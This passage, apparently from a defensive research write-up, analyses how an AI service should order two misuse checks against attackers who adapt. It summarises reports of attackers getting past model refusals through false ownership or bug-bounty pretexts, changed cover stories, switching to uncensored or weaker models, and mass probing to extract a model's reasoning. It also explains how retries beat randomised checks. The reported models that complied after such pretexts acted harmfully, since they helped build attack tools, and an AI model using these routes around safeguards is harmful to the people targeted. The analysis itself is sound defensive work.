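| 50% | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 75% | 18% | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| 100% | 0% | 6% | 36% | 60% |

All the rules tie when half the attackers switch, because 60% of attacks are then type Y and each check alone would catch 36% of the total. The same calculation applies if every attacker switches partway through a month. Always running A is ahead for the month unless the switch comes in the first half.

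Uncertainty about *p* alone does not justify a mix. If there is a 70% chance that nobody switches and a 30% chance that everybody does, always running A catches 50.4% on average, well above 36%. A mix makes sense if the worst case matters most, or if the rule affects how many attackers switch.

The ordering rule probably affects how many attackers switch from type X to type Y, because it changes how much they gain by switching. When A always runs, a type Y attack is ten times as likely to get through as a type X attack (100% compared with 10%). When B runs on a tenth of requests, it is about five times as likely (94% compared with 19%). Under the 40% rule, both types get through 64% of the time, so switching gains nothing. If 30% of attackers would switch when A always runs, reserving a tenth of requests for B catches more attacks overall as long as fewer than 26% switch under that rule.

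Type X attackers may also leave instead of switching. Always running A then does better than the 40% rule until five-sixths of them have left.

### If type Y attacks do more harm

So far, every attack has counted equally. If a type Y attack does *h* times as much harm as a type X attack, and the service wants to prevent as much harm as possible, the break-even between always running A and the 40% rule becomes

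*p* = (6 − *h*) / (6 + 4*h*)

When both types do equal harm, the 40% rule prevents more harm than always running A once more than 50% of type X attackers switch to type Y. That threshold falls to 29% when type Y does twice the harm, and to zero when it does six times the harm. At ten times the harm, always running A is the worse choice even before anyone switches. If each type X attack does one unit of harm, 100 of today's attacks could do 80 + 20 × 10 = 280 units. Always running A prevents 72 of those units, and the 40% rule prevents about 101.

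But always running B prevents 120 units of harm, more than either. It also gives the best guarantee against attackers who want to do as much harm as possible. They would keep sending type Y attacks, and 40 of every 100 would get through, doing 400 units of harm. Running A on any share of requests would let more type Y attacks through. If attackers switched to type X, every attack would get past B, but 100 of them would do only 100 units of harm.

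A learner that counts each detection as 1 would still settle on A. The service would have to set the reward for a type Y detection to 10, which means estimating the harm of each attack type before learning starts.

### If both checks can run on a tenth of requests

Suppose a 10% larger budget lets the service run both checks on a random tenth of requests and one check on the rest. A service that always runs A would add B on that tenth, catching 72% + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 73.2% of today's attacks and 6% of attacks if attackers switched entirely to type Y. The 90% rule gives the same protection against type Y but lowers today's catch rate by 6 points.

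A service that wants the highest guaranteed catch rate should run A on 44% of requests and B on 66%, with 10% getting both. It would then catch 0.44 × 0.9 = 39.6% of type X and 0.66 × 0.6 = 39.6% of type Y. The break-even stays at one half, because an extra run of either check is worth the same there.

### How many real attackers adapt

*p* can be only partly inferred from published evidence on misuse. Cisco Talos' *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026) analyses prompt logs from machines on which attackers ran AI tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. Most of these attackers hardly needed to adapt. They typically told the model that they owned the target system or were taking part in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report security flaws, and the model complied. The analysts found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks.

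When models refused, the attackers reacted in different ways. One, who was looking for flaws in Telegram apps that handle cryptocurrency, spent a long time trying to persuade a model to help, then switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. Another, who was building a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic, kept claiming that the devices involved were virtual machines. The model kept objecting, but it had already written the basic tool. In a third case, the model called a bulk-email operator's plan "phishing-adjacent", but dropped its objection when the operator changed the story and claimed that the recipients were former users of the same site.

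Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more determined attackers. According to the company, staff at the Chinese AI developer Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, then switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Another AI developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to make Claude reveal its reasoning, then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

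An attacker who tests thousands of methods would soon find that A catches no type Y attacks. The break-even depends on the share of attacks that such attackers send, so even a small group can pass it. If 5% of attackers adapt and each sends 20 times as many attacks as the others, they send 51% of all attacks, which is just past the break-even.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. Here, by contrast, the most common hacking techniques changed little between the first and second halves of the year. But these techniques describe what people wanted Claude to help with, and their ways of getting past its guardrails could still have changed. Similarly, 84.4% of the accounts used Claude for evasion, but to evade victims' security software rather than Claude's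 guardrails.

The only data on how people react to refusals come from users who were mostly not criminals. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) studied public logs of people who used ChatGPT to write stories, many of them sexually explicit. After a refusal, 17% of the next sensitive prompts repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% after an answer. 83.1% of first jailbreak attempts came at the start of a series of related prompts, so they were not reactions to a refusal in that series.

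If attackers behave like these users, many would choose a method in advance and some would try again. Retrying is a problem for a randomised defence. Suppose A always gives the same verdict on the same text. If A always runs, it will block a type X attack that it recognises however often the attacker resends it. Under the 40% rule, A is absent 60% of the time, so three attempts give that attack a 94% chance of getting through at least once. The service could reduce this risk by using a secret formula to assign each text to a check, so that identical copies always go to the same one. An attacker could still get a new assignment by making a small edit to the text.

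### What the logs can and cannot show

Logs can show that some attackers adapt and how they do it, but not what share of all attackers do, because each collection leaves out different people. Hackers accidentally exposed the Talos logs, as Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports, so those logs probably overrepresent careless attackers. Anthropic warns that its case studies "aren't typical misuse". The 832 accounts include only people whom the company caught and whose activity it could describe in detail.

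This selection could bias an estimate of *p* in either direction. Attackers who adapt well may never get caught, while those who give up after one refusal leave little to study. A company may also mistake someone who moves to a rival's model for someone who has given up. Logs from attackers' own machines can show such moves, and Talos used them to follow one attacker to the uncensored model.

We also can't tell from these sources whether attackers respond to the order of checks. Most of the refusals Talos describes came from the model itself, and none of the logs includes a comparison of what attackers did after different guardrails ran.

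A service that keeps running both checks could estimate the mix of attacks itself. Suppose it runs A on 90% of requests and B on 10%, and one week A catches 300 attacks and B catches 12. Dividing each count by the check's share of requests and its detection rate gives 300/(0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 370 type X attacks and 12/(0.1 × 0.6) = 200 type Y attacks. Type Y makes up about 35% of the total, well below the 60% at which B would catch as large a share of attacks as A. The estimate is rough because B caught only 12 attacks, and it requires detection rates measured some other way, such as with planted attacks.

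### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases from the earlier sections. "Live" means that the defender learns while the system is in use.

| Case | Feedback the defender sees | What the attacker knows | Order learned live? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Greedy on data streams | Every filter's result on a sample of dropped records | No attacker | Yes | At most four times the lowest possible cost once the stream is stable |
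| Cascading bandits | Results up to the first detection | No attacker in the basic model | Yes | Regret grows only logarithmically while detection rates stay constant |
| Policing model | Crimes found where officers patrol | Offenders never react | Yes | The area with more crime eventually gets every patrol |
| Unsupervised sensor selection | Whether tests agree, but not which is right | No attacker | Yes, the stopping point | Finds the best stopping point only under weak dominance |
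| Exp3 | Result of the chosen check | The algorithm and all past choices | Yes | Comes close to the best single check on the same attacks |
| Policy regret | Result of the chosen check | The algorithm and all past choices | Yes | No algorithm does well against every attacker with unlimited memory |
| Scanning a vehicle's network | Results at the scanned locations | Only the results of its own attacks | Yes | Catches 20% of attacks, the same as random scanning |
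| Intrusion alerts | Number of alerts of each type | The policy and past investigations | No, trained in a simulator | Losses about 50% lower than with an even split |
| Calibrate-Then-Delegate | Labelled examples collected in advance | Not tested against attackers | No | Beats sending the least certain cases to the expert |
| Anthropic's probe and classifier | Prepared training examples | Responses to their own attempts | No | One serious weakness in about 198,000 test attacks |
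| Self-Evolving Defense | An LLM judge's verdict on finished tasks | The agent's answers, but not its policies | No, it learns new policies live | Attack success 7 to 80 percentage points lower than with no defence |
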